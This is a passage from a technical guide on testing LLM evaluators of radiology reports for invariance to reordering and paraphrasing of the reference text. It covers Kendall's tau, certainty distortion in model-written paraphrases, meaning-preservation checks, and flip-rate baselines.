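Dependent sentences can then stay together as a block. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) does something similar, shuffling groups of k consecutive sentences while preserving the order inside each group. This was meant to make shuffled texts harder to recognise, and the models' performance fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five. Fixed-size blocks can still separate "It has grown" from its subject if a boundary falls between them, so an invariance test should build its blocks from the marked dependencies. The alternative is to rewrite dependent sentences so that they stand alone, which has its own drawbacks.

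The tester then samples from the possible orders, of which there are 120 for five units and 40,320 for eight. Most of them are about equally far from the original and from its exact reverse, so a small random sample may contain no mild or drastic changes. Lapata avoided this by dividing the orders into eight bands according to their distance from the original and drawing one from each. In *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization*, Barzilay, Elhadad and McKeown (2002) found that the same news sentences can have many acceptable orders, but that sentences on related topics tend to stay together. A tester who wants to imitate the habits of different radiologists should therefore keep the findings about each organ together, though full shuffling is a harsher test.

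For every sampled order, the tester records the distance from the original. Kendall's tau, which also serves to compare evaluators' rankings with experts', is convenient for this:

τ = 1 − 2S / (N(N − 1)/2)

N is the number of units, and S is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that restores the original order. Tau is 1 for the original order and −1 for its exact reverse. *Content Modeling Using Latent Permutations* (2014), which applies tau to whole sections, notes that a random order scores 0 on average. Exchanging the first and last of ten sentences gives S = 17 and a tau of 0.24, even though the other eight sentences have not moved.

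Finally, someone who has not seen the original reads the new version and writes down what each pronoun, comparison and connective refers to. A second person compares the answers with the original. The equivalence checks used for paraphrases also apply here. A language model's estimate of how natural the text sounds is a poor substitute for these readers. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) tested GPT-2, a much weaker model than current ones, on 1,871 narratives. GPT-2 rated the original order as more predictable in 86% of cases when the measure covered the whole text. When the researchers shuffled only the earlier sentences and measured the predictability of the last one, the figure was 50%, the same as chance. A better model would not solve this problem, because a shuffled report can read smoothly and still be wrong.

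### A five-sentence report

Consider this reference for a chest CT scan:

- A: There is a nodule in the right upper lobe.
- B: It has grown since the previous scan.
- C: There is a cyst in the liver.
- D: Heart size is normal.
- E: There is no pleural effusion.

Only B depends on another sentence. If the tester keeps B directly after A, the pair moves as one block, which leaves four units and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of the 120 possible orders. In the other 96, B opens the report in 24 and directly follows the cyst, heart or effusion sentence in 24 each. A reader might still work out the right meaning in some of those 96, but the tester would have to judge them one by one.

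| Order | Swaps (S) | Tau | What has grown, as a reader would take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D E | 0 | 1.0 | The nodule |
| A C B D E | 1 | 0.8 | The cyst |
| B A C D E | 1 | 0.8 | Unclear |
| C A B D E | 2 | 0.6 | The nodule |
| D A B E C | 4 | 0.2 | The nodule |
| E D C A B | 9 | −0.8 | The nodule |

The order A C B D E begins: "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe. There is a cyst in the liver. It has grown since the previous scan." Each sentence is intact and the text is fluent, but "it" now refers to the cyst. A growing lung nodule may be cancer, while a simple liver cyst is usually harmless, so the doctor could miss the reason for a biopsy. If the candidate correctly states that the nodule has grown, an evaluator that marks this as unsupported has read the shuffled reference correctly, and the test is at fault.

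This harmful order is a single swap from the original, while E D C A B is close to a complete reversal and keeps every claim. Tau therefore measures how much the order has changed, but not whether the meaning has stayed the same.

Of the 23 permitted orders other than the original, eight need one to three swaps, nine need four to six, and six need seven to nine. Drawing two from each group would give a small sample with a good spread. The average tau over all 24 orders is 0.1 instead of 0, because B never moves ahead of A. Tau also depends on whether N is the number of sentences or the number of blocks. Reversing the four blocks gives −0.8 with sentences and −1 with blocks, so testers should publish which they used.

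### What rewriting costs

A long report with many dependencies may have few permitted orders. The tester can get more orders by rewriting B as "The nodule in the right upper lobe has grown since the previous scan". Choi and colleagues define a rewrite as valid if a reader can understand the new sentence with no context and it is true in the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its context.

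Their definition deliberately excludes what a sentence only implies, and their annotators could delete words such as "therefore", which they did in 3.5% of 200 sampled sentences. In the collapsed-lung example, such a deletion would remove the radiologist's explanation, so it is safer to keep those two sentences together.

Rewriting sentences so that they stand alone is also hard. In the training data of Choi and colleagues, 60% of the sentences needed changes, 31% could already stand alone, and annotators judged 9% impossible to rewrite with small edits. On a sample of 100 sentences that needed changes, two of the researchers rated 78.5% of the human rewrites sufficient and correct, against 67.5% for the best model. The model's figure is out of date, but the human one suggests that a tester should expect mistakes. Articles on medical and mathematical concepts were harder than those on popular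 subjects because they assumed more background knowledge.

Some sentences can't be rewritten to stand alone, and the fact-checking system in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) leaves them unchanged. A reordering test should keep them with the sentences they depend on.

Even a perfect rewrite changes the wording, so the test mixes reordering with paraphrase. Human rewrites in the test data of Choi and colleagues were on average 23% longer than the originals. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) limits the change by telling the model to stay as close as possible to the original sentence. That helps, but to separate the two effects, a tester needs a third version of the reference, with the rewritten sentences in their original order. Comparing this version with the original shows the effect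 of rewriting, and comparing it with the shuffled version shows the effect of order.

Even after B is rewritten, half of the 120 possible orders of the five-sentence report put "The nodule in the right upper lobe has grown" before "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe", and the later sentence can sound like the discovery of a second nodule. The tester could merge the two into "A nodule in the right upper lobe has grown since the previous scan". That leaves four sentences and 24 orders, the same number as keeping the original pair together, unchanged.

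### Why an evaluator might react to order

Some word-overlap measures change when the reference is reordered because their formulas depend on word order. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the original five-sentence report is the candidate and E D C A B is the reference, the longest series is the 16 words of A and B, out of 32 in total, so ROUGE-L is 0.50. With the misleading order A C B D E as the reference, it is 0.78. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DiffVP*, saw the same weakness with generated CT reports. Their system improved significantly on other measures but not on ROUGE-L. After comparing the reports with the radiologists' versions, they attributed this mainly to differences in section order.

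A language model has no such formula, and the proposed causes are less certain. One conjecture is that the model pairs lines by position. FineRadScore (Huang and colleagues) numbers the candidate's lines, and the worked examples in its instruction present corresponding lines in the same order in both texts, so the model may tend to compare the candidate's third line with the reference's third line. Moving the reference's first sentence to the end would test this, because it shifts every other sentence by one place while keeping nearly all neighbours together. In a ten-sentence report, this order has a tau of 0.6. An evaluator that pairs by position should do worse on it than on other orders with the same tau.

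Another conjecture is that the model attends unevenly across the reference, so that a finding in the middle influences the verdict less. To test this, a tester could move one finding that the candidate omits to the start, middle and end of the reference, keeping the other sentences in order. If the evaluator detects the omission less often when the finding is in one of those positions, then position affects its verdicts.

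A disordered text may also be harder to understand. Lapata found that people's average ratings of comprehensibility fell from 5.3 out of 7 for the orders closest to the original to 4.0 for those furthest from it, and that average reading time per sentence rose from 5.8 seconds for the closest orders to 7.3 for the more distant ones. Language models may have the same difficulty with a shuffled radiology report, but this is conjecture, and many such reports are lists of findings that depend little on their order.

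The last proposed cause is the limited set of corrections an evaluator can return. FineRadScore can delete, replace or insert a line, but it cannot move one. It is instructed only to match content, so a moved line should not count as an error. If the model nevertheless treated the reports as ordered lists, it would delete the line in one place and insert it in another. For a nodule that needs follow-up, that could mean two errors of 2 points each. Huang and colleagues measured some effect of order, but when the two reports differed only in order, FineRadScore returned well under one correction per report on average, so it can't be correcting every moved line. They did not test what caused the corrections it did return. A tester could find out by searching the output for pairs in which the evaluator deletes a finding and inserts the same finding elsewhere.

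## Paraphrasing the reference and checking that the meaning is kept

Unlike reordering, paraphrasing changes the sentences themselves, so any sentence can lose the side of the body, the size of a finding or the radiologist's degree of doubt. A language model can write hundreds of paraphrases in minutes, and most of the tester's work is checking which ones keep the radiologist's meaning.

### Kinds of paraphrase

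If a model rewrites a reference freely and the evaluator's verdict changes, the tester can't tell whether the cause was an abbreviation, a new sentence structure or a detail lost in the rewrite. Making one kind of change at a time avoids this problem.

| Kind | Example | Easiest way to produce it | Typical fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms and abbreviations | "ETT 4 cm from carina" → "Endotracheal tube 4 cm from carina" | Rule | "PE", meaning pulmonary embolism, becomes "pleural effusion" |
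| Syntax | "There is an opacity at the left base" → "The left base shows an opacity" | Model | "No large effusion or pneumothorax" becomes "No pneumothorax or large effusion", so "large" may no longer cover both |
| Merging or splitting sentences | "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." → "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." | Rule or model | "Left effusion and atelectasis" becomes "Left effusion. Atelectasis.", which loses a side |
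| Number against category | "80% stenosis" → "Severe stenosis" | Rule | The new version loses or invents precision |
| House style of another institution | Terse notes → full sentences under subheadings | Model or expert | "R/o bullae" (air pockets that the radiologist suspects) becomes "No bullae" |

Rules work well for changes that a dictionary or a list of cut-offs can define. An expert checks each entry once, and a program then makes the same replacement everywhere, except for entries like "PE", whose meaning depends on the context. Replacing numbers with categories is just as easy to automate, but the original and the paraphrase rarely entail each other, so results for these changes belong in a separate group.

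Language models are better at changing sentence structure. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased test questions by giving GPT-4.1-mini one randomly chosen tip at a time, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or slightly compressing the sentence. Other prompts asked for a tone, such as "confident". Asking for a confident tone may be harmless for an arithmetic question, but it would encourage a model to remove expressions of uncertainty from a radiology report.

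They also discarded paraphrases that changed too little. They divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8. Paraphrases of short radiology sentences easily fail this test. "No pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" score 1. It therefore makes more sense to apply such a filter to a whole reference than to single sentences.

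People also make mistakes when they paraphrase. Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, paid online workers to reword the instructions for language tasks. A manual review rejected 20.3% of the results because they were not paraphrases of the original, and another 6.6% for bad grammar or duplication. Radiologists would probably make fewer mistakes paraphrasing radiology reports, but someone still has to check their paraphrases.

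Rewriting a reference in another house style changes its wording, length and layout together, which makes it the most realistic kind of paraphrase and the hardest to check. For *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. The Taiwanese reports use abbreviations such as "Rt" for "right", while the American ones are longer and often have subsections. The German reports were machine-translated, which produced phrases like "Gastric tube subphrenically blanked out". GPT-4 rewrote all 240 in the style of MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of chest X-ray reports. Turning that German report's phrase into fluent English requires guessing what the radiologist meant, and nobody can check the guess without the German original. Testers should remove references with unclear passages before paraphrasing.

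### How paraphrasing changes certainty

A paraphrase can keep every finding in a radiology report and still change how sure the radiologist sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that mentions COPD, a chronic lung disease, as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A language model's paraphrase says that COPD is the cause, and a doctor who relied on it might begin treatment too early.

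They write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text x_o and its rewritten version x_M, the change is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. Increases and decreases also get separate figures.

Scoring the certainty of each text on its own worked badly. An older classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it, so the scores barely separated the two. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the texts directly. The model receives them as Text A and Text B, with no indication of which is the original. It reasons about the sources of certainty in each and chooses one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite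 order. If the two answers favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

To validate this judge, 129 people with university degrees rated pairs from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the average human rating than a typical individual's did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.47 against 0.34. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more rater, but the average rating of people who disagree this much is not a precise standard. The pairs also came from scientific findings, so the study did not test the judge against radiologists' ratings of radiology text.

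In a separate control, other models rewrote scientific sentences to raise, lower or preserve their certainty. The judge detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases, but it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain.

In the radiology experiment, five models paraphrased 800 sentences from the Findings sections of MIMIC-CXR. Belem and colleagues chose half of the sentences because they contained an expression of uncertainty, such as "suggests". The last column of the table gives the ratio of increases in certainty to decreases, counting both the paraphrases and the versions from a second task, in which the models simplified the sentences for patients.

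| Model | Paraphrases with changed certainty | Increases per decrease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.8% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 0.6 |

Four of the five models made sentences more certain more often than they made them less certain. In one example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size". The paraphrase omits "appears" and the detail that the heart is at the upper limit of the normal range ("top normal").

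Some of the reported shifts are doubtful. For example, the judge rated a paraphrase saying it was "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid around the heart" as much more certain than the original, which called such fluid "difficult to exclude". If the judge was wrong as often on radiology sentences as in the control, the figures in the table correspond to true rates of about 14% to 31%.

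Larger models did not reliably do better. The rate was 11% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4-mini was judging its own paraphrases, but an older classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order. Stronger models have since appeared, so a tester should measure the rate for the model that will write the paraphrases.

When the models rewrote whole Findings sections, the judge found changed certainty in only 2% to 5% of the sentences it could match. Most sentences in an ordinary report contain no hedge to lose, which probably explains much of the difference. However, nobody has validated the whole-report method against human ratings. Even at these rates, if changes occurred independently, 18% to 40% of ten-sentence reports would contain at least one.

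Repeated paraphrasing makes the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences with increased certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the share with decreased certainty stayed roughly constant. A tester who wants five versions of a reference should therefore make each one from the original.

Better prompts helped only partly. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion in scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1% by adding instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the level of certainty. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removed the bias but left most of the individual errors. They did not test these prompts on radiology sentences. Removing the randomness from the models' output made distortion more frequent.

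### Five checks and one faulty paraphrase

Suppose a reference reads "The opacity in the right lower lobe may represent pneumonia", and its paraphrase reads "Pneumonia is causing the opacity in the right lower lobe". The table shows how five kinds of check would probably handle this pair, judging by experiments with similar texts.

| Check | Tends to catch | Tends to miss | The lost "may" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
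| Embedding similarity | Garbled or truncated text | Changes to one important word | Missed |
| Entailment in both directions | Added or missing claims | Suspicions that the model reads as facts | Caught in principle, sometimes missed |
| Comparison of extracted facts | Changed sides and sizes | Anything that the list of facts leaves out | Caught only if the list includes certainty |
| Second language model | Most differences that its instruction names | Errors that it shares with the writer or the evaluator | Probably caught if the instruction mentions certainty |
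| Expert review | Differences that matter clinically | Slight shifts, and slips due to fatigue | Caught |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the control sentences of Belem and colleagues, the median similarity was close to 1 even though the certainty had changed. Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) inserted multiple errors into CT reports in *CTest-Metric*, and BERTScore, which is based on embeddings, fell by only about 0.02. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), the average similarity between generated answers and reference summaries was above 99% for all four models tested, yet an entailment model classified only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers as entailment. High similarity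 therefore does not show that two texts mean the same thing. Low similarity is more useful, because in the control data it usually indicated an incomplete sentence.

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Faghih and colleagues ran one in both directions and kept a paraphrase only if both scores reached 0.75. The pneumonia pair should fail, since the original, "may represent pneumonia", follows from the paraphrase but the paraphrase doesn't follow from the original. In practice the models are less strict. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes one that inferred that a girl steals from a sentence in which a sales associate only accuses her of stealing. A similar error may let the pneumonia paraphrase pass the check.

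These models also produce false alarms. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compared 1,000 correct sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the bare answers, such as "Paris", and found an average score of only 0.27. The comparison is a little unfair because "Paris" alone makes no claim, but radiologists also write in fragments, and comparing those with full sentences may cause the same problem.

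Comparing facts means extracting them from both texts and checking them one by one. In *CT-FineBench*, Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026) turned reference CT reports into questions about attributes such as the location, size and margin of each finding, then answered them from the candidate report and scored the answers. A measurement gets full credit if it is less than 10% off and half credit if it is up to 30% off. This tolerance suits grading candidates better than checking paraphrases, because a paraphrase should not change any numbers. The questions also come only from the reference, so they would miss a finding that appears only in the other text.

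A general-purpose language model can compare the two texts directly. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the original question and its paraphrase were interchangeable, and combined its answer with the entailment check. Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Agreement was lowest on school mathematics problems, at 92.4%, but rose to about 97.7% when a second model also had to agree. The extra check reduced the average number of paraphrases per problem from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini.

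The stricter check made the most difference for models that were already stable. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result over all the wordings. With GPT-5 as an additional judge, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases can therefore account for much of a good model's apparent instability, so testing a good evaluator requires a cleaner test set than testing a poor one.

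Their instruction covers constraints, sentiment and assumptions but not certainty. A version for radiology should explicitly mention certainty, sides, sizes and negations. It should also have the model list differences instead of answering yes or no, so that an expert can see what the model flagged.

Experts have clinical knowledge that the other checks may lack; for example, they know that "r/o bullae" expresses a suspicion. They are less dependable on small changes, because they disagree about whether the certainty has shifted. In the certainty study, three of the researchers labelled 150 control pairs, and their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for pairs with a deliberate shift in certainty but 0.22 for pairs that were meant to be equal. Most radiologists should notice a change as clear as the one from "may represent" to "is causing".

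### How published tests checked their paraphrases

In the FineRadScore study, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase some of the candidate reports and asked radiologists to check that the meaning was the same. This is the most thorough check among the radiology tests, though Huang and colleagues don't report how many paraphrases the radiologists rejected. Such judgments can be subtle. In the same experiment, a radiologist corrected a line to "Stable post CABG with intact sternal wires", and FineRadScore corrected it to "Sternal wires from coronary artery bypass graft surgery are stable". Huang and colleagues treat these as similar in meaning, but a wire that was already broken on the last scan can be stable without being intact.

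For ReXamine-Global, one clinical expert checked 10 randomly chosen reports out of the 240 that GPT-4 had rewritten. Even if all ten were sound, many of the others could have been faulty. If 60 of the 240 rewrites had been faulty, a random sample of ten would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

*CTest-Metric* used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rephrase candidate CT reports, and acknowledges that the edits were not independently validated for fidelity. A changed score may therefore reflect a faulty edit.

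The most detailed figures come from outside medicine. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from standard benchmarks and had GPT-5 look for alterations that made a question unanswerable or changed its correct answer. GPT-5 found 5 failures in 2,400. That result covers typos, deleted function words, and split or merged words, but not paraphrases. The criterion is also weaker than mutual entailment, since a question can lose a detail and keep the same answer. In a reference, the lost detail may be one the evaluator needs to grade a candidate.

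Three experts checked a smaller sample of these alterations, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs in 94% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.2%. If the 94% refers to the same yes-or-no question, GPT-5 flagged too few alterations to explain the 6% disagreement, so most of the disagreements would have to be alterations that GPT-5 accepted and the experts rejected. The failure rate would then be several percent.

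GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three annotators rated them from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Romanou and colleagues mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to make sure that the annotators used the whole scale. About 98% of the ratings for the actual paraphrases were 4 or 5. But a high quality rating doesn't establish that the meaning is the same, because a fluent paraphrase that drops a "may" could still earn a 4.

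### When the checker shares the evaluator's blind spots

GPT-4o both wrote and rated the paraphrases in Brittlebench. In the experiment of Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote and checked the paraphrases, was one of the 13 models tested, and was one of the four models that graded answers to the factual questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to check them, but all three models come from OpenAI and may share some weaknesses.

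In a test of evaluators, the most damaging overlap is using the same model as checker and evaluator, because both jobs require deciding whether two texts agree. Suppose 10 of 100 paraphrases drop a hedge and the model overlooks the change in both roles. It accepts those ten paraphrases as the checker and keeps its verdicts on them as the evaluator, so the test counts them as successes.

Oversensitivity can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose all 100 paraphrases keep the original meaning, but the model misreads 12 of them as different. As the checker, it rejects those 12, so it never grades with them as the evaluator. The measured flip rate is then 0% when it should be 12%.

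Using a checker from another company helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Testers can measure this by giving both models the same accurate paraphrases and the same planted errors, such as dropped hedges and swapped sides. If each model misses 10% of the planted errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 1% of the errors will get past both. If they miss nearly the same 10%, the second model will catch almost none of the errors the first one misses.

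### An order of checks

The easiest check to run is a program that compares the numbers, side words, negations and hedges in the original and the paraphrase. It flags the pneumonia pair because "may" has disappeared without being replaced by another hedge. It will also flag many harmless changes, but it doesn't depend on using a language model to interpret the text. Embedding similarity can filter out incomplete output at this stage.

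The next checks test whether the reference and its paraphrase entail each other and ask a language model from a different family than the evaluator whether the meaning is kept. These checks should flag doubtful paraphrases without discarding them, because automatic rejection could remove sound paraphrases that the evaluator would have misread.

Experts then read every flagged paraphrase and a random sample of the rest, mixed together so they can't tell which were flagged. Suppose a tester has 300 paraphrases and the automatic checks flag 90. The experts read those 90 plus a random 60 of the other 210, so they read 150 instead of 300. If all 60 are sound, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged paraphrases are faulty. If some are faulty, the tester looks for a pattern, adds it to the program's list and repeats the procedure. Two experts should read each pair independently,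 at least where certainty is in question.

The experts should finish reviewing the paraphrases before anyone runs the evaluator. Reviewing only the paraphrases that changed a verdict would save time, but it would remove the faulty ones that caused a change and keep the faulty ones that didn't, so the review could only lower the flip rate.

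## Measuring whether the verdict changed

After experts have approved the altered references, the tester grades each candidate against both versions and compares the verdicts. The differences are easy to count but harder to interpret, because some verdicts would have changed on a second grading even with the same reference, and others may have changed correctly because the experts missed a faulty paraphrase.

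The most detailed methods come from 2026 studies that altered something other than the reference. *JudgeSense*, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reworded the grading instruction, while *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the candidates. Their methods also work for references, but their results do not show how often a reworded reference changes a verdict.

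### Six measures

In the table, v is the verdict with the original reference, v′ the verdict with the altered one, v″ the verdict on a second run with the original, and e the experts' verdict. There are n items.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Flip rate | F = (number of items where v′ ≠ v) / n |
| Repeat baseline | B = (number of items where v″ ≠ v) / n |
| Excess flip rate | E = F − B |
| Mean score shift | D = (sum of v′ − v over all items) / n |
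| Change in agreement with experts | ΔA = A(v′, e) − A(v, e), where A is a measure such as kappa or Kendall's tau |
| Change in the ranking of systems | Kendall's tau between the rankings under the two sets of references (1 means no change) |

If the verdict is a score on a fine scale, nearly every score may change a little. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a flip, or use a cut-off that matters in practice, such as the score below which a radiologist rechecks the report.

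Suppose an evaluator marks 200 candidate reports as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). When the references are paraphrased, 11 verdicts change from unacceptable to acceptable and 11 change the other way. The mean score shift is (11 − 11)/200 = 0, but the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed, is 22/200 = 11%. Someone who checked only the mean would wrongly conclude that the paraphrases had no effect.

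The evaluator's agreement with experts can also stay the same when its verdicts flip. If it originally agreed with the experts on 160 reports, and 11 flips corrected a wrong verdict while 11 others made a right verdict wrong, it still agrees with them on 160.

The ranking of systems may still change. Suppose 100 of the reports come from system X and 100 from system Y, and the evaluator originally accepted 62 from X and 70 from Y. If all 11 flips from reject to accept are in X's reports and all 11 flips from accept to reject are in Y's, the totals become 73 and 59, so X overtakes Y even though the overall acceptance rate is unchanged.

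*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that a model's correlation with human ratings can stay nearly the same when its instruction is reworded, even if its individual verdicts change. The experiment tested five models on several kinds of judgment, with five wordings of each instruction. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the usual wording and the best one differed by at most 0.02 in their correlation with those ratings. Agreement among the five wordings, measured by kappa, averaged 0.40 over the models and kinds of judgment in the detailed results (the paper's text gives a lower figure, 0.24), while agreement among five runs with the same wording reached 0.89.

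The effect of wording on rankings depended on the task. When models graded one set of dialogues, the four systems ranked in the same order under all five wordings. When they graded answers to reading questions for correctness, the average tau between rankings was only 0.18. That task compares each answer with a reference, but the experiment did not vary the references. Systems of similar quality can also swap places by chance, so a tester should repeat the grading with the same wording and compare the rankings before attributing a change to the wording.

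### Separating wording from chance

Language models can return different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from their output. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. At temperature zero, 2.8% differed for one model and 7.9% for the other. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so some of these differences may be due to order.

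Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. It is different from the repeat baseline, which is how often two gradings of the same item disagree. If 10% of an evaluator's verdicts on an item differ from the majority, two gradings of that item disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

Weng and colleagues show why the baseline matters. Their evaluators judged whether an AI agent had behaved safely under a written policy. The researchers changed the policy's syntax, replaced words with synonyms or moved its exceptions to the front, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning. Each flip rate in the table is the published baseline plus the published excess rate.

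| Evaluator | Flip rate | Repeat baseline | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini have similar flip rates, but rewording seems to explain most of Gemini's flips and few of GPT-5.4-mini's.

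The figure for GPT-5.4-mini may be too low, however. Weng and colleagues took the majority of three gradings as each item's original verdict, but calculated the baseline by comparing single gradings with each other. A single grading usually disagrees less often with a majority than with another single grading, so the subtraction probably removes too much. Comparing each grading with the majority would give a baseline about half as large, and GPT-5.4-mini's excess would then be about 4.5 points. A separate test in the same study also found that this model's verdicts flipped significantly more often after rewording. Testers can avoid this problem by calculating both rates in the same way, for instance from single gradings throughout.

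Even a correctly calculated excess can make a noisy evaluator look steady. Let a be the probability that the evaluator accepts a candidate with the original reference, and b the probability that it accepts the same candidate with the altered one. One grading with each reference gives different verdicts with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two gradings with the same reference differ with probability 2a(1 − a) for the original and 2b(1 − b) for the altered version. Subtracting the average of these two leaves

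E = (a − b)²

If paraphrasing lowers the probability of acceptance from 1 to 0, the excess is 100%. If it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the most likely verdict also reverses, but the excess is only 4%.

The formula requires repeat gradings with both references. If the tester repeats gradings only with the original, the excess can be negative even when the wording has an effect. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, the flip rate is 42% and the original's repeat baseline is 48%, so the excess is −6 points.

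*JudgeSense* ran each of the two wordings twice, so each model graded each item four times. Its 880 items covered four tasks. Relative to the repeat baseline, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 3.4 points when models chose the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, and 5.7 when they judged whether a statement was accurate. Agreement fell by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Merging the five ratings into two groups reduced that drop to 7.4 points, so much of the difference came from the finer scale. Flip rates are therefore not directly comparable between evaluators that use different scales.

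An experiment in *JudgeSense* shows how noise can hide the effect of wording. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through an agent program instead of a direct connection, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between the two shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the evaluator had become less stable.

For this reason, *JudgeSense* does not interpret results for models that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. A tester can also grade each version several times and compare the majority verdicts. In Yagubyan's experiment, the majority verdict from three gradings matched the majority from all 50 about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 gradings. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15. If the hospital will grade each report only once, the tester should also report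 the flip rate for single gradings, since that is the instability the hospital will experience.

The tester also needs a rule for handling missing verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash returned badly formatted output in 153 of the comparisons by Weng and colleagues. The excess is 7.6 points if these are left out and 26.6 points if each is counted as a flip. When the gap is this wide, the tester should publish both figures and state how often the evaluator failed to return a verdict.

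### Correcting for faulty paraphrases

In the example with 200 reports, suppose the repeat baseline is 4%, so the excess is 11 − 4 = 7 points. Experts later find that 5% of the paraphrases changed the meaning in a way that should have changed the verdict, and that the evaluator did change its verdict on 80% of these.

Let q be the share of faulty paraphrases, s the flip rate on the faulty ones and f the flip rate on the sound ones. The overall flip rate mixes the two groups:

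F = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Solving for f gives

f = (F − q × s) / (1 − q)

With F = 0.11, q = 0.05 and s = 0.80, the flip rate among sound paraphrases, f, is 0.07/0.95, or about 7.4%. Out of 200 paraphrases, 10 are faulty and account for 8 of the 22 flips, which leaves 14 flips among the 190 sound ones. Chance explains about 4 of the 7.4 percentage points, and the wording explains the remaining 3.4 or so, about half of the original estimate.

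The correction is accurate only if the estimate of q is. Suppose experts had read a random sample of 60 paraphrases and found 3 faulty ones. That is also 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. If q were 1%, f would be 10.3%, and if q were 14%, the formula would give a number slightly below zero. A sample this size can show that the paraphrases are mostly sound, but it is too small for this calculation. It is better for experts to read all 200 and remove the faulty ones, so that the tester can count the 14 flips directly.

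A tester can also easily overestimate s by taking it from a sensitivity test in which "no pneumothorax" became "pneumothorax". Faulty paraphrases usually contain subtler changes, such as a missing "may". If the evaluator detects only half of these changes, f is 8.9% instead of 7.4%.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

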